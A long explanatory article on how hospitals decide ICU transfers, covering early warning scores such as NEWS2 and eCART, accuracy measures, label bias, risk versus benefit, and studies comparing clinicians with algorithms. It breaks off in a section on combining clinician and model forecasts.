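# Who should decide ICU transfers: clinicians advised by algorithms, or algorithms alone

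## How a patient comes to be transferred to intensive care

An intensive care unit (ICU) is the part of a hospital for patients whose breathing, circulation or other vital functions are failing or may soon fail. Some patients go there directly from an operating theatre. Others get worse on a general ward or in the emergency department, and doctors have to decide whether to move them. That move is called an ICU transfer, and a move out of the unit is called an ICU discharge. Many hospitals now use algorithms to estimate each patient's risk of deterioration, meaning a worsening that ends in ICU transfer, cardiac arrest or death (the exact list of events varies by study). The algorithm shows a number or raises an alarm, and a clinician then decides whether to move the patient.

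### From the first abnormal reading to a bed

The process starts when a nurse measures a patient's vital signs. Abnormal vital signs precede most unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned ICU admissions, according to the scoping review *Systems for recognition and response to deteriorating emergency department patients*. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, recommends that staff check every adult inpatient's vital signs at least every 12 hours unless a senior clinician decides otherwise. NHS nurses commonly convert the readings into NEWS2, the current version of the National Early Warning Score. An early warning score estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from vital signs and other records. NEWS2 adds up points for six measurements, including breathing rate and temperature, and adds two more points if the patient needs extra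 oxygen.

Suppose a woman of 70 is on a medical ward with pneumonia. In the morning her breathing and pulse are a little fast, and her National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is 3. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), when the total is between 1 and 4, the registered nurse decides whether to take readings more often or call for help. By the afternoon the woman needs oxygen through a mask, which raises her score to 5. The nurse must now inform the medical team immediately and ask for an urgent assessment by someone trained in acute illness, usually a ward doctor. That doctor examines the patient, starts treatment and decides whether to bring in critical care staff. In its additional guidance, the College expects an assessment within 30 minutes of an urgent call, and a senior review within 60 minutes if the patient has not improved.

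In the evening she no longer knows where she is. New confusion adds three points, bringing her score to 8, above the emergency threshold of 7. The nurse alerts a doctor of at least specialist registrar grade, and a team with critical care skills comes to the bedside, including someone who can secure an airway. This is a rapid response team, which British hospitals often call a critical care outreach team.

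Even a score of 8 does not automatically send a patient to intensive care. On the Royal College of Physicians' chart, the team is to "consider" transfer to a high-dependency unit or an ICU. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), the longer report behind the chart, is a little firmer, stating that emergency assessment should "usually" lead to transfer to a higher-dependency area. It describes the score as an aid to clinical assessment and no substitute for judgement. It also recommends that a clinician's concern should always override the score where the clinician thinks it necessary to escalate care. A worried nurse may therefore call for help for a patient who scores 2, but the recommendation does not extend to ignoring a score of 8.

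If the ward team thinks a patient needs intensive care, NICE recommends that the decision to admit involve both the consultant responsible for her on the ward and the consultant in critical care. The recommendation does not specify whose view prevails when they disagree. The critical care consultant, or intensivist, usually knows things the ward team does not, such as who else is waiting and which patients in the unit are nearly well enough to leave.

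Then someone has to find a bed, often a bed manager, who matches patients to beds across the hospital. Bed managers do not judge who is ill enough for intensive care, but the supply of beds affects that decision. Grieve, O'Neill and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients*, used records from 49 NHS hospitals in 2010 and 2011. Clinicians assessed 13,011 eligible ward patients for intensive care and transferred 38.4% of them. Among patients matched for how ill they were, 43.4% went to the ICU when many beds were free (a median of seven) and 33.1% when few were (a median of two). Guideline Central's *ICU Admission, Discharge, and Triage Guidelines* also list bed availability as a consideration for admission, along with diagnosis, prognosis and the patient's potential to benefit.

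The same data give some idea of how much this depends on judgement. More than half of the matched patients had a NEWS of 6 or less. The hospitals were not using NEWS at the time, since the College launched it only in 2012, and Grieve and colleagues calculated the scores from measurements that clinicians had recorded at the bedside. Still, a rule that called critical care staff only for a score of 7 or more would have missed most of the patients whom clinicians considered for a bed.

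The details differ between countries and hospitals. *Guidelines on Recognizing and Responding to Clinical Deterioration Outside the ICU* (Honarmand, Wax and Penoyer, 2024), written for the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine, strongly recommends a rapid response team with explicit calling criteria in every part of the hospital. It makes no recommendation on whether a physician must lead the team. On weaker evidence, it suggests that hospitals consider the concerns of patients and families when deciding whether to call the team, and that responders know how to ask patients what they want from treatment. Patients' wishes matter for transfer because a patient who does not want a ventilator may gain little from an ICU bed, however high her risk score.

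### What the ICU adds, and what a wrong decision costs

ICU staff can take over functions that a patient's body can no longer manage. Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Aims to Catch Critically Ill Children* (2026) gives breathing tubes and blood pressure drugs as examples, and both are just as central to adult intensive care. The ICU also has more nurses per patient and monitors vital signs continuously, whereas a ward nurse may take readings hours apart. In the British system, levels 0 and 1 are ward care, level 2 is high-dependency care and level 3 is intensive care. The options therefore often include a high-dependency bed, which may be enough.

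Organs can fail while a patient waits for a late transfer, but it is much less clear how many deaths delay causes. The systematic review *Delayed Admission to the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality* includes a study by Phua and colleagues in which 51.0% of patients who reached the ICU indirectly, within 72 hours, died in hospital, compared with 20.4% of those admitted directly. It also includes a study by O'Callaghan and colleagues in which 36.2% died after a delay of more than three hours and 32.8% died without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Impact on outcomes of measuring lactates prior to ICU* cites a study by Churpek and colleagues of 3,789 patients already on wards, which linked delays of six hours or more to higher hospital mortality.

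None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the delay, because patients who go to a ward first may differ in unrecorded ways from those who go straight to the unit. The same problem affects *Initial Ward Admission Followed by Early Respiratory Intermediate Care Transfer*, a study of a unit one step below intensive care. Patients who spent time on a ward first died more often, although they had been no more ill on arrival by a standard severity score. The paper warns against concluding that the route caused the deaths, or that the first decision was wrong in any given case.

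The harm from an unnecessary transfer is less visible. The patient may undergo invasive treatment she did not need, and she occupies a bed that another patient may need. *Impact of delayed admission to intensive care units on mortality* (Cardoso, Grion and colleagues, 2011) describes a Brazilian hospital where critically ill patients waited when the unit was full.

Raw mortality figures are also a poor guide to the average benefit of transfer. In the unadjusted data of Grieve and colleagues, 28-day mortality was 31.7% with transfer and 18.7% without, mainly because clinicians send sicker people to the ICU. The researchers then used chance variation in free beds to compare similar patients, and estimated that transfer lowered mortality by 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 26.4 points to an increase of 16.6. Clinicians therefore make this decision without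 firm knowledge of its average effect, and an algorithm would have to learn it under the same uncertainty.

### Four arrangements of authority

*The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* explains that researchers divide a rapid response system into an afferent limb, which detects the deterioration and calls for help, and an efferent limb, which responds. Algorithms were first used in the afferent limb. How large a role they have in the efferent limb depends on who holds final authority, which is the power to make the decision that staff carry out, whatever anyone else recommends.

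| Arrangement | What the algorithm does | Who decides on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Score display | Shows a score on a chart or screen | Clinicians, who also decide whether to call for help |
| Automatic summons | Calls a nurse or a rapid response team | The clinicians who respond |
| Recommendation with override | Recommends that the patient move | A clinician, who may act against the recommendation |
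| Full automation | Orders the move without a clinician's approval | The algorithm |

On paper, NEWS2 displays a score with firm instructions for responding to it, but a nurse has to read the total and telephone for help. In 2017, the Royal College of Physicians saw advantages in software that would calculate the score and send the alert automatically.

St. Luke's, a health network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, uses software to summon help automatically on all 16 of its campuses. The software, the Deterioration Index from the medical records company Epic, gives each patient a score between 0 and 100. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke's Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* reports that a score above 60 sends an alert to a remote centre, where a nurse monitors all the patients on screens. If a patient is getting worse quickly, the alert may go straight to the care team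 or the rapid response unit. One nurse, Anna Stone, had just noticed a patient's raised heart rate when a critical care doctor hurried in, before she could open the chart and decide whether to call anyone. The alert had replaced her decision to call, but the doctor still had to decide what to do next.

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey runs the same index at 11 hospitals. The index updates every 15 minutes and alerts the rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest-risk threshold, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) also describes an alert that activates the team automatically. After the rollout, the share of high-risk hospital stays with a team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while ICU transfers did not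 rise significantly. Perhaps the teams saw more patients and judged most of the extra ones fit to stay, or perhaps earlier treatment on the ward made some transfers unnecessary.

An automatic summons calls a clinician to assess the patient, so a false alarm results in an unnecessary visit. Under recommendation with override, the algorithm advises transfer, and a clinician who keeps the patient on the ward has overridden it. The hospital can count these overrides and track what happened to the patients. Under full automation, staff would still move the bed and connect the ventilator, but no clinician would have to agree to the transfer first.

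St. Luke's and RWJBarnabas automate the summons but not the transfer decision. Full automation would also be hard to reconcile with NICE's recommendation that two consultants take part in the decision to admit. Two American health systems and one English guideline are too little evidence to rule out that some hospital lets an algorithm order ICU transfers. The two systems do show that alarms that bypass the ward nurse are in routine use, and that hospitals can adopt them while leaving the transfer decision to clinicians.

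### How to read a score's accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity are two common measures of a score's accuracy. In a group of 1,000 ward patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate, sensitivity is the share of those 50 whom the score flags. At 60% sensitivity, it flags 30 and misses 20. Specificity is the share of the other 950 whom the score does not flag. At 94% specificity, it flags 57 of them by mistake and correctly does not flag the remaining 893.

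| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 57 | 87 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 893 | 913 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The team at the bedside cares most about positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who do deteriorate. Here it is 30 out of 87, or 34%, so about two alarms in three are false even though the score is right about 94% of the patients who stay well. Stable patients outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. On a ward where only 20 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 12 true alarms and about 59 false ones, a positive predictive value of 17%. A hospital can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more patients who deteriorate. NICE leaves the threshold to each hospital and asks for regular review.

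AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who will deteriorate as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who will not, with ties counting half. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs of patients, and an AUC of 0.80 would mean that the score puts 38,000 of them in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC measures only ranking, two wards can have the same AUC but very different numbers of false alarms. None of these figures measures whether a flagged patient would be better off in the ICU.

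### Who should have the last word

In *Intensive Care Unit Transfer Decisions*, a comment in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wang, Johnson and Katz (2023) asked in the subtitle whether these decisions are science or art. Some people would let clinicians make the final decision because they see the patient's colour, hear from the daughter that her mother is not herself, and know what treatment the patient would refuse, and little of this may be in the algorithm's data. Opponents reply that if clinicians reject sound recommendations more often than they correct bad ones, patients die who would have lived had staff followed the algorithm. Others favour selective automation, in which the algorithm decides alone where it is reliable and clinicians decide the rest. The disagreement is largely about facts: how much clinicians know that the algorithm does not, whether they use that knowledge well when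 they overrule it, and whether the two together do better than either alone.

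## What the algorithm predicts, and why high risk is not the same as benefit

An algorithm that ordered ICU transfers would act on a number whose meaning depends on how its developers built it. Early warning scores estimate risk, but a doctor with one free bed needs to know how much the ICU would improve each patient's chances. High-risk patients often stand to benefit greatly from the ICU, but not always, and ordinary hospital records are much better suited to estimating risk than benefit.

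### How developers build a score

Developers begin by choosing the inputs. NEWS uses only what a nurse can observe at the bedside. The electronic Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (eCART), a proprietary product, adds demographic details and laboratory results, as Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) built a much larger model, F-WIN, at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and describe it in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*. It has 647 inputs, 480 of them from laboratory tests. No child gets every test, so the developers filled each missing result with the median from their training data, which means F-WIN treats a child who hasn't had a test as if the result were typical.

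Developers also have to choose how far ahead to predict. Tweedy and colleagues trained seven models to predict a transfer 24, 12, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 hours ahead, and averaged their predictions. Most children never went to the ICU, so they had no transfer time to count back from, and the researchers picked a random moment in their stay instead. They left out stays shorter than 30 hours, which guaranteed at least six hours of records for a prediction made 24 hours ahead.

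Developers must also choose the event that the model learns to predict, called the training outcome or label. For eCART, it is cardiac arrest, ICU transfer or death. This choice causes most of the problems described below.

The model turns the inputs into a number. NEWS uses fixed points printed on the chart, so a given breathing rate earns the same points whatever the patient's age or blood results. The current version of eCART is a gradient-boosted machine, which combines a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a few questions (is the breathing rate above 24, and if so, is the patient over 70?) and is fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. The same breathing rate can therefore count for more in one patient than in another. Nobody can check hundreds of trees by eye the way a nurse can check a NEWS total.

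Finally, someone sets the alarm threshold. When Tweedy and colleagues set F-WIN's threshold so that 90% of the children who stayed well raised no alarm, the model caught 74% of deteriorations 24 hours ahead, and 7% of its alarms were correct. With a stricter threshold, at which 95% of those children raised no alarm, 10% of alarms were correct, but the model caught only 58% of deteriorations. Most alarms were false because fewer than 1% of stays ended in the event that F-WIN predicts.

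### Six scores on the same patients

Hospitals have had few direct comparisons to help them choose an early warning score. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 adult hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System between March 2019 and November 2023. Three were proprietary AI scores (eCART, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index), and three were points scores (NEWS, NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score, or MEWS). Deterioration meant a direct move from ward to ICU, or death on the ward, within 24 hours of a reading. It happened in 4.6% of stays.

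To compare alarms fairly, the researchers set each score's moderate-risk threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5 and its high-risk threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7.

| Score | Type | AUC | Median warning time at the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
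| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 5 hours |

eCART came out clearly ahead. The more surprising result is that NEWS, which needs no computer, beat the Epic index that St. Luke's and RWJBarnabas use to summon help. The Rothman Index's zero needs some explanation. The researchers entered a warning time of zero whenever a score never reached its threshold, so a median of zero means that at least half of the deteriorating patients got no useful warning from that score at that setting.

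The false alarms matter more for the question of who should decide. At the moderate-risk threshold, 17.3% of eCART's alarms were true, compared with 6.3% for the Epic index. At the high-risk threshold, 23.3% and 14.5% were true. A hospital that moved a patient to the ICU on every high-risk eCART alarm would move roughly three patients who were not about to deteriorate, by the study's definition, for each one who was. For a system that calls a nurse, eCART would still be a real improvement over NEWS. At the high-risk threshold, it would have caught 1,473 more deteriorations while flagging 4,809 fewer patients.

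Regulators had not separated the better scores from the worse ones. When Edelson and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared only eCART and the Rothman Index among AI early warning scores. The Epic index, the most widely available of them, had not been formally vetted. Edelson and Churpek also co-authored the 2026 study by Pulick and colleagues, which builds on eCART, so confirmation by researchers who do not work with that score would be valuable.

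A newer comparison, in children, had a similar result. On 22,180 stays from 2023 and 2024, F-WIN had an AUC of 0.91 at 24 hours and did better than a bedside points score and two systems for recording clinicians' worry. Here too, the developers ran the comparison, at their own hospital. A version with 62 inputs did about as well as the full model with 647, which suggests that most of the inputs add little.

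### The label is a record of past decisions

In the Yale data, 13,179 of the 16,693 stays with a deterioration included a transfer from ward to ICU, so about four fifths of the events that the scores were meant to predict were clinicians' decisions. At one campus, 1.3% of stays included such a transfer, and at another 5.1%, although 2.1% of patients died at both. The second campus had older patients, and there may be other good reasons for the gap. Still, a model trained only on the second campus's records would predict a much higher risk of "deterioration" for ward patients than one trained only on the first's.

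A record of a transfer does not show whether the patient was deteriorating or a cautious doctor had an empty bed. Tweedy and colleagues criticise an earlier children's model on these grounds, because its developers trained it to predict any ICU transfer. They point out that whether a patient is transferred depends on clinicians' subjective judgement, staffing and how full the ICU is.

Grieve and colleagues found that British hospitals transferred fewer patients when beds were scarce, and a related study shows how this distorts transfers as a training label. Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, followed 12,380 ward patients whom critical care staff had assessed at 48 hospitals. When the unit had at least two empty beds, 37.6% of patients went to critical care within a week, compared with 25.0% when it had none. The mean severity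 score was 15.2 in both groups, and clinicians recommended critical care for similar shares of patients (37.2% and 35.8%). A model trained on the recommendations would therefore avoid much of the distortion, but hospital databases usually store where the patient went, and a doctor's recommendation is harder to extract.

A model with no information about beds reflects the average ICU bed supply during its training years. If the hospital later opens ten more ICU beds, the model's predictions of who "needs" the ICU won't adjust until someone retrains it.

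The label also reflects clinicians' habits. In the study by Harris and colleagues, patients over 80 had about 40% lower odds of being recommended for critical care than other patients, after adjustment for how ill they were. *The challenge of admitting the very elderly to intensive care* describes an earlier French study, ICE-CUB 1, in which only one in eight patients over 80 with a condition that might warrant intensive care was admitted. Many of those refusals may have been right, because the patient was too frail to benefit or did not want treatment. A model given patients' ages but not their frailty or wishes would capture only that old people are transferred less often. Including deaths in the outcome partly offsets this.

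Frequent use of the ICU is also not a sign of good judgement that a model should copy. *Hospitals With the Highest Intensive Care Utilization Provide Lower Quality Pneumonia Care* compared 2,812 American hospitals and found that older pneumonia patients received worse care where ICU admission was most common.

When the algorithm only advises, a doctor can discount its score for patients she thinks it misjudges. Under full automation, the hospital would carry out the old pattern directly. The algorithm's orders would enter the records as new ICU transfers, and the next version would train on them, with less and less independent evidence of what a clinician would have done.

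Tweedy and colleagues tried to improve the label by counting a transfer only if, within the next 12 hours, the child died, received drugs to support the circulation, needed a breathing tube or started new non-invasive ventilation (breathing support through a mask). This excludes precautionary transfers, but the label still depends on doctors' decisions, such as when to insert a breathing tube. It also leaves out children who went to the ICU early and, because of the close attention they received there, never needed these treatments.

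### How treatment hides risk

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia and a NEWS of 8 gets fluids, stronger antibiotics and more oxygen from the rapid response team, and by morning she is well enough to stay on the ward. The database holds a high score followed by neither a transfer nor a death. Training on her case pushes the model towards treating such readings as safe, although she was safe only because the team came. An evaluation would count the alarm that brought the team as false.

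This is probably common. Pulick and colleagues had physicians review the records of 3,995 hospital stays in which eCART had raised an alarm, and the physicians judged that 2,480 of the patients had deteriorated. Of those, 721 went to the ICU after the alarm and 357 died in hospital, so at least 1,402 (57%) did neither. An outcome defined by ICU transfer or death would have counted these patients as never having deteriorated. Some would have recovered without extra treatment, but the reviewers could not tell which.

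Some of the "false" alarms at Yale must have been of this kind. Rapid response nurses at four of the seven campuses received mobile alerts during the study, so the alerts may also have changed the outcomes. An alert that led to successful treatment on the ward counted as a false alarm, while one that led to a precautionary transfer counted as a correct prediction.

### Benefit as a difference between two chances

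Let S₁ be a patient's chance of survival if transferred and S₀ her chance if she stays on the ward. Then

benefit = S₁ − S₀.

Her risk of dying on the ward is 1 − S₀. A high risk leaves room for a large benefit, but she benefits only if the ICU can lower that risk. An example with two invented patients and one free bed illustrates this.

| | Survival on the ward (S₀) | Survival in the ICU (S₁) | Risk on the ward | Benefit |
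|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A, 84, advanced cancer and sepsis | 10% | 14% | 90% | 4 points |
| Mrs B, 58, severe pneumonia | 70% | 90% | 30% | 20 points |

A risk score ranks Mr A first, but transferring 100 patients like him would save four lives, compared with 20 for 100 patients like Mrs B. These figures cover only survival, not how each patient would live afterwards or what each would want.

Past treatment makes the ranking worse. Suppose the hospital has always sent nine in ten patients like Mrs B to the ICU, where 10% of them died, and kept the rest on the ward, where 30% died. The recorded death rate is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%, and a model trained on those records would predict a 12% risk of death for her. If the hospital then kept patients like her on the ward because the model had rated them low-risk, 30% of them would die.

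To calculate a benefit, researchers need both S₁ and S₀, but each patient goes to only one place. They therefore have to find groups of similar patients who went to different places for reasons unrelated to how ill they were.

### What studies of benefit have found

Thomas Valley and colleagues did this in *JAMA* in 2015 for 1,112,394 older Americans with pneumonia, using where the patients lived. Healio's *Discretionary ICU admission for pneumonia improves survival rates* (2015) reports that, before any adjustment, 35.9% of patients admitted to an ICU died within 30 days, compared with 11.7% of those on general wards. That gap is as misleading as the raw British figures. Some hospitals send pneumonia patients to the ICU much more readily than others. According to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, 36% of patients who lived relatively close to a hospital that readily did so went to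 an ICU, compared with 23% of those who lived farther away.

Distance serves here as an instrumental variable, something that affects the treatment a patient receives but is otherwise unrelated to whether she survives. Any difference in deaths between the near and far groups should then come from the extra ICU admissions. MDedge's *ICU care improves survival without raising costs* reports adjusted mortality of 14.8% with ICU admission and 20.5% without, a benefit of 5.7 percentage points.

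That estimate covers only the 13% of patients whose admission depended on where they lived, not those whom every hospital or no hospital would have admitted. If 13% of patients changed treatment and each gained 5.7 points, deaths in the near and far groups would differ by only about 0.7 points, and a modest flaw in the comparison could produce or hide a difference that small. One likely flaw is that hospitals with high ICU use may give worse pneumonia care in general, which would make the estimate too low. The result is good evidence that some patients whom doctors consider borderline have a lot to gain from the ICU, and a ranking by risk would place many of them in the middle of the list.

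*Effect of Systematic Intensive Care Unit Triage on Long-term Mortality* (Guidet, Leblanc and colleagues, 2017) reports ICE-CUB 2, a French trial that randomised 24 hospitals and enrolled 3,036 critically ill patients aged 75 or over. None had active cancer, and most had been fairly independent before. At 11 hospitals, the programme asked emergency and ICU doctors to recommend intensive care for every eligible patient, while the other 13 continued their usual practice. The programme hospitals admitted 61% of patients to intensive care, against 34% at the others, but more of their patients died within six months (45% against 39%).

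The programme's patients were sicker on arrival. After adjustment, the relative risk of death at six months was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.14), so the trial found no clear effect. Deaths in hospital remained higher under the programme after adjustment. Guidet and colleagues suggest that more ICU admissions may have led to earlier decisions to withdraw life support, but they did not collect the data to check.

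ICE-CUB 2 is weaker evidence against benefit than it may look. The researchers designed it to detect a six-point difference in mortality between the groups. With 27 extra admissions per 100 patients, each extra admission would have had to lower the chance of death by about 22 points to produce that difference. If each had lowered it by the 5.7 points that Valley found (in younger patients, over a shorter period), the adjusted difference between the groups would have been about 1.4 points, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The trial does count against a rule that sends every critically ill older patient to the ICU on the expectation of a large gain. Doctors kept the final decision throughout, and more than a third of patients in the programme hospitals still did not go to the ICU.

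Other natural experiments have had mixed results. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* used the deciding physician's specialty as the instrument for 8,201 patients and found that ICU admission had no significant effect on deaths. *Critical care access and outcomes in residents of inpatient-care catchment areas* compared critically ill people across Japan. Those living in areas with no ICU were 11.1 percentage points less likely to enter one, and their hospital mortality was 0.96 points higher after adjustment. If the difference in ICU admission were the only cause, admission would lower a patient's risk of dying in hospital by nearly nine points, but areas without ICUs surely differ in other ways too.

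How much a patient benefits from the ICU also depends on where they would otherwise go. *Impact on 6-month outcomes of hospital trajectory in critically ill older patients* compared ICE-CUB 2 patients treated in the ICU, in intermediate care and on ordinary wards. After adjustment, patients on ordinary wards fared worse than those in intermediate care, but survival did not differ significantly between intermediate care and the ICU. Choosing the ICU over intermediate care may matter much more for patients already on ventilators. In *Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients*, a Japanese study of pneumonia, mortality was 7 to 10 percentage points lower in the ICU than in high-dependency units, depending on the method. An algorithm that could recommend only the ICU or a ward would miss intermediate care, which suits many older patients.

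### Who gains most

Harris and colleagues used the number of free beds as their instrument. Among all patients assessed, they estimated that admission within four hours lowered 90-day mortality by 7.4 percentage points, a result that chance could explain. Among patients whom the bedside clinician had recommended for critical care, the estimated reduction was 16.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 31.3).

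Grieve and colleagues used the same cohort of patients, so their study is not an independent check, but they broke the estimate down further by age and NEWS. They compared outcomes at different levels of bed supply for "marginal" patients, for whom one more free bed would change the doctor's decision. Among patients aged 75 and over, transfer lowered 28-day mortality by an estimated 11.6 percentage points when the NEWS was above 6, 4.8 points when it was 5 or 6, and 1.0 point when it was lower. Among younger patients, transfer lowered mortality by an estimated 8.4 and 2.1 points in the two higher NEWS groups and raised it by 1.4 points in the lowest. The intervals around all six estimates include zero, and some extend more than 20 points beyond it.

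At face value, these estimates favour the risk scores, because sicker patients gained more. But the cohort excluded patients with existing limits on treatment, and many people who, like Mr A, are very ill and have little to gain from intensive care have such limits. Risk may be a fair guide to benefit among patients whom clinicians have already judged suitable for the ICU, but a poor one across a whole ward, where an algorithm with final authority would have to work.

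The same analysis offers some evidence that clinicians select patients by likely benefit. The patients they transferred gained an estimated 10.1 points, while those they kept on the ward would have done an estimated 3.3 points worse in the ICU. Part of that difference comes from factors missing from the data, such as frailty. The evidence is weak because the intervals overlap widely.

The evidence on age is mixed. Clinicians in this cohort were less willing to recommend patients over 80 for intensive care, although the estimated benefit rose with age. A randomised trial in older patients found no clear gain. A developer could therefore defend several different answers about how much weight an algorithm should give to age.

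### Models that recommend treatment

A different approach is to predict which treatment a patient needs. Pulick and colleagues argue that a model trained on ordinary records can only imitate current practice, because the records show what treatment patients received, which may not be what they needed. They therefore had physicians define the correct treatment.

The researchers began with 919,319 hospital stays between 2007 and 2020 in four American health systems. In 91,131 of them, eCART had at some point placed a ward patient in the top 5% of risk. The researchers drew 1,000 of these stays from each system for review, and 2,480 remained after exclusions and the removal of false alarms. For each one, a reviewer read the notes from before and after the alarm and listed the treatments that would count as lifesaving, even if the patient had died before receiving them. The models used about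 50 kinds of measurement available at the time of the alarm to predict which of the ten most common treatments the reviewer had listed. The researchers excluded treatments already under way from the inputs so that the models could not base their predictions on the ward team's decisions.

The models were trained on data from three health systems and tested on 622 stays from the fourth. Averaged across model types, the AUC was 0.866 for drugs that correct an abnormal heart rhythm, 0.788 for antibiotics and similar drugs, and 0.660 for anticoagulants. It was 0.671 for invasive ventilation and 0.669 for drugs that support blood pressure and the heart's pumping. The models were therefore close to their weakest on ventilation and circulatory drugs, the treatments that matter most for a transfer. Only 53 patients in the test data needed a ventilator and 49 needed the circulatory drugs, so these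 figures are less certain than the others.

The models could still be useful on a ward. Only 12% of the patients who needed circulatory drugs had received any before the alarm, and 46% of those who needed a rapid infusion of fluid had received one. A prompt at the time of the alarm might lead to earlier treatment, but the study measured only how well the predictions matched the reviewers' lists, and no clinician acted on the predictions.

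This goes partway from predicting risk to predicting benefit. The label no longer depends on whether the ICU had a bed that day, and a patient rescued on the ward now counts as someone who needed rescuing. But "lifesaving" is the opinion of a physician who knew how the case turned out. Nobody measured survival with and without the treatment, so the models cannot distinguish a patient whom a ventilator would save from one who would die on it. They also do not predict whether the patient should move, since treatments such as fluids and antibiotics are available on any ward. The researchers had also removed the false alarms, which made up 38% of the stays they reviewed, so the test does not show what the models would recommend for patients who needed nothing.

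Grieve and colleagues came closer to scoring benefit itself. They used their estimates to build a simple model to predict which ward patients' chance of survival would rise by more than 10 percentage points with transfer. The predictors included age and severity, but also assessment during weekday working hours and outside winter, which describe the hospital's circumstances more than the patient's illness. The researchers wrote that the model needed testing elsewhere before anyone considered it for routine care.

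## Clinicians and algorithms compared on the same patients

Researchers have seldom tested whether algorithms forecast deterioration better than the doctors and nurses on the ward. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, cite a review of 24 studies of machine-learning models for deterioration, none of which compared the model with clinicians' forecasts about real patients. The existing direct comparisons have conflicting results. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers questioned the clinicians and what they counted as a correct forecast.

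### The Toronto study

Verma and colleagues trained a neural network on 22,361 general internal medicine stays at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The network estimates a patient's risk of death or ICU admission, mainly from vital signs and laboratory results averaged over six-hour blocks. Because deaths and ICU admissions were rare, the researchers also counted transfers to a small monitored unit when training the network. Nurses and physicians said they would accept at most two false alarms for every true one, so the researchers set the alarm threshold to match.

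From the end of April to the end of August 2019, a research assistant visited the ward on weekdays and asked clinicians which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care at any point in the stay. The clinicians made 3,374 forecasts about 960 stays: 1,264 from attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge), 1,097 from residents (doctors in specialist training) and 1,013 from nurses. The hospital had no early warning system at the time, so no score could have influenced the answers. For each stay, the researchers picked one clinician's forecast at random and compared it with the highest risk the model had given the patient in the previous 48 hours. They repeated the draw 500 times and reported the median results.

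In 61 of the 960 stays, the patient died or went to the ICU. The model's AUC was 0.77 and the clinicians' was 0.64, which looks like a clear win for the model. On another common measure, the F1 score, the two were level, at 0.32 for the model and 0.33 for the clinicians. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV) and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV).

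NEWS did much worse than either, with an F1 of 0.12. Residents (0.38) and attending physicians (0.37) did better than nurses (0.27), but the researchers had not designed the study to compare the professions. They collected forecasts only during weekday working hours, and clinicians may forecast worse at night, when fewer staff are on the ward.

The study's most useful results come from splitting the patients by who had flagged them.

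| Who flagged the patient | Patients | Died or went to the ICU | Went to the ICU | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 60.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Model only | 23 | 34.8% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| Clinician only | 54 | 26.5% | 7.8% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 872 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

The clinicians and the model agreed on 92.0% of patients, but they would have agreed on about 90% even if each had assigned the same number of flags at random, because both rated nearly everyone as low-risk. At least one of them flagged 88 patients, and both flagged 11 of those (12.5%).

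A hospital that followed only its clinicians or only the model would have missed, at the time of the forecast, some patients who later died or entered the ICU. About 14 of the 54 patients flagged only by a clinician had one of these outcomes, as did about eight of the 23 flagged only by the model. More than half of all such events, about 32 of 61, happened to patients whom neither had flagged.

### Did combining the two help?

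Verma and colleagues tried the simplest combination, which treats a patient as high-risk if either the clinician or the model does. They report that it caught 49% of deaths and ICU admissions at a PPV of 33%, "improving sensitivity by 16%" over clinicians alone and by 24% over the model alone. This wording understates the result because the gains are in percentage points. The counts in the table show that clinicians alone caught about a third of these events and the model alone about a quarter, so the combination caught nearly 50% more than the clinicians and twice as many as the model.

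Yet the combination's AUC was 0.71, below the model's 0.77. This looks like a contradiction, but it follows from the way AUC treats a yes-or-no answer. AUC compares pairs of patients, and a clinician who flags both or neither has tied them, which counts half. Averaged over all pairs, this works out as

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2.

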